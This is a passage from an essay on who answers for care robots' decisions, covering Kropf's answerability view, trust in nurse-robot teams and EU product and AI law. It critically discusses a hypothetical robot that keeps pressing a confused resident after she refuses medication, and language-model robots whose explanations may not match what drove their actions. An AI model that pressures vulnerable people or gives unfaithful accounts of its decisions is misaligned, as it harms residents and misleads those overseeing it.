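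The kind of program matters at least as much for assigning responsibility as whether it reasons about morality. Matthias contrasts symbolic systems, whose rules engineers can read and correct, with neural networks, which they can only test from outside. The ethicists' clauses are symbolic, so a robot that uses them can reason about duties and still leave a clear record of how it decided. An optimiser that learned its behaviour through a neural network might leave a poor record, even with a simple goal.

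### Can a robot answer for its own decision?

Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, thinks the daughter could fairly demand an explanation from the robot itself. He calls a robot answerable if others may justifiably demand an explanation from it, and accountable if they may justifiably blame or praise it. He concludes that care robots can be answerable in a limited sense but not accountable.

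Kropf argues that a demand for an explanation is justified if an action affects someone's interests, or if there is another good reason to ask, such as maintaining trust in a shared home. Neither condition requires the one who acted to be a person. In his example, a Nao robot leads a discussion group and reveals private stories about a resident called Tom. If another resident had done this, Tom could have asked her why. The robot's disclosure affects Tom's interests in the same way, so he may ask the robot.

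Kropf argues that a robot's programmed priorities and learned patterns function as reasons, because they lead it to choose one action over another and it can report them. This is his answer to the objection that a robot has no reasons to give. He also thinks people can demand an explanation from a robot that didn't intend the result. People can demand one from a nurse who accidentally spills coffee on a patient, and they often learn that it was an accident only when she explains.

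He thinks a good explanation must be sincere and reflect moral standards that others could accept. Robots can meet the second requirement, in his view, through the standards their designers give them. They can be sincere only in the minimal sense that their statements reliably reflect the processes behind their actions. They can't reflect on those processes or commit to doing better. They also feel no remorse and can't meaningfully accept punishment, so it makes no sense to hold them accountable.

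In the missed-dose case, a useful answer from the robot might be, "She said no twice, and her record listed her as able to decide for herself." This would lead the daughter to the out-of-date record. Kropf allows that "I'm sorry" can serve as an answer even though the robot feels nothing, but an apology would be less useful here because it wouldn't explain what went wrong and might make the daughter feel that the matter was closed.

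Even minimal sincerity is hard to guarantee if the robot runs on a language model, because the model's explanation may not match what produced its action. Kropf thinks we can rule out conscious deception, but a false explanation would mislead the daughter even without intent. She would be better off with a record that ordinary software made as the robot decided, showing what the robot heard, what it read in her mother's file and which options it considered.

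Andtfolk and Estman (2026) take the opposing view in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*. They argue that robots execute programmed functions and can't bear responsibility, so it stays with caregivers, designers and institutions. Their argument draws on caring science, the academic study of caring in nursing, and on the Finnish theorist Katie Eriksson, for whom caring is a compassionate response to another person's suffering. On this view, responsibility is both an inner commitment and a professional duty. It includes being able to answer for one's actions to the person one cares for, which takes more than following rules.

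Neither paper blames the robot, and they disagree mainly about whether its explanation counts as an answer. Kropf worries that sending every question to the designers would overlook what the robot did in the particular situation. That is a good reason to have robots record and explain their decisions. But somebody has to make sure that the explanation is accurate and reaches the daughter, and the robot can't take on that duty. Andtfolk and Estman are more convincing on this point, though they don't say how caregivers, designers and institutions should divide the responsibility.

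An explanation alone would probably not satisfy the residents interviewed in Finnish care homes, who also wanted somebody they could negotiate with. Participants in the experiment by Soares and colleagues held a robot nurse less responsible than a human nurse, so they may also expect a person to answer for the robot's decisions.

### Trusting the robot and the staff together

If a robot can't be accountable, it is unclear whether residents should trust it. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* concludes that for now they shouldn't, partly because there may be responsibility gaps when someone has to repair the harm a robot has caused. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting Social Robots*, argues that trust in a social robot must rest on an independent judgment of the product's reliability. This matters because the robot's social manner involves a kind of pretence, which encourages trust but could also undermine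 it. A resident might trust a robot with her medicine because it remembers her grandchildren's names, but that is no evidence that it can recognise when she is confused.

*Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López, 2025) proposes placing trust in teams of people and robots instead of in the robot alone. This suits the medicine round, where the resident's safety depends on the robot and the nurse together. Suppose the robot misjudges one refusal in 200, in a home with 12 refusals a day. If a nurse reviews every refusal and catches nine out of ten mistakes, one mistake gets past both about every five and a half months. If she has time to review only half, one gets through about every month. The robot is equally reliable in both cases, but the residents have much better reason to trust the first arrangement.

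The calculation also shows why a care home needs more than a good test result for the robot. Someone has to test the team when it is weakest, probably at night. Trust in a team also brings back the problem of many hands unless residents and relatives know which member will answer their questions.

### What European law requires

European law sets safety rules for products and makes certain companies pay when a defective product injures someone. It mostly doesn't address whether anyone deserves blame. The main rules take effect at different times.

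| Rule | Date from which it applies | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defective products, without proof of fault |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | 20 January 2027 | Safe design and construction |
| AI Act (2024/1689), listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |
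| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | The same |

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the resident could claim against the robot's maker and possibly against the software supplier. She would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is intended for, so the maker of a care-home robot could hardly argue that it did not foresee confused residents. They must also consider the effects of any ability the robot has to keep learning after it is sold.

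If the technology is so complex that the resident would find it excessively difficult to prove her case, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the maker disproves it. She could therefore receive compensation even where Matthias would find nobody to blame. The maker may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some cases.

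The directive doesn't normally make the care home liable for using the robot. However, a home that substantially altered the robot without the maker's involvement, perhaps by installing a different language model, could count as its manufacturer. Claims that the home or the nurse was negligent depend on national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

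The directive also protects residents better against missed doses than against pressure. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If the robot pestered a woman into swallowing a harmless, effective tablet she had refused, she would probably have no claim under it. Laws on consent may help her, but a maker who thought only about product liability would have some reason to build a robot that keeps pressing after a refusal.

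The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to only some care robots. They cover robots whose AI is a medical device, or part of one, if the medical-device rules require an outside body to check the device. This usually excludes robots that only remind people to drink or play music. The duties also cover robots that use AI for purposes the Act lists, such as inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices. A companion robot that does this may count as high-risk even if it has no medical purpose.

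The maker of a high-risk system must enable people to understand it well enough to oversee it, and to override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should make it harder for a care home to make a night nurse responsible for supervising a robot without giving her the means to do so.

One part of the Act comes closer to a moral rule. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A robot that kept pressing confused residents until they accepted something dangerous could break this rule. But the ban concerns what the system does to people, so a maker can comply without giving the robot any concept of exploitation.

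The Machinery Regulation covers robots as physical machines. It addresses crushing and collisions, and also requires makers to consider psychological stress from interacting with a machine. Where relevant, autonomous machines must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do. This would support Landuyt's demand that a delivery robot signal its intentions in a corridor, but the regulation doesn't specify how a robot should weigh a refusal against a missed dose.

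The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard and requires makers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. The standard is voluntary, though following such a standard is a common way for makers to show that a machine is safe.

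None of these rules requires a care robot to reason morally. They require makers to build safe products and people to supervise high-risk AI. A trolley that locks its drawer and calls a nurse could comply without weighing moral duties. A robot that judges which refusals to accept would have to meet the same requirements, and its maker might find it harder to show that those judgments are safe.
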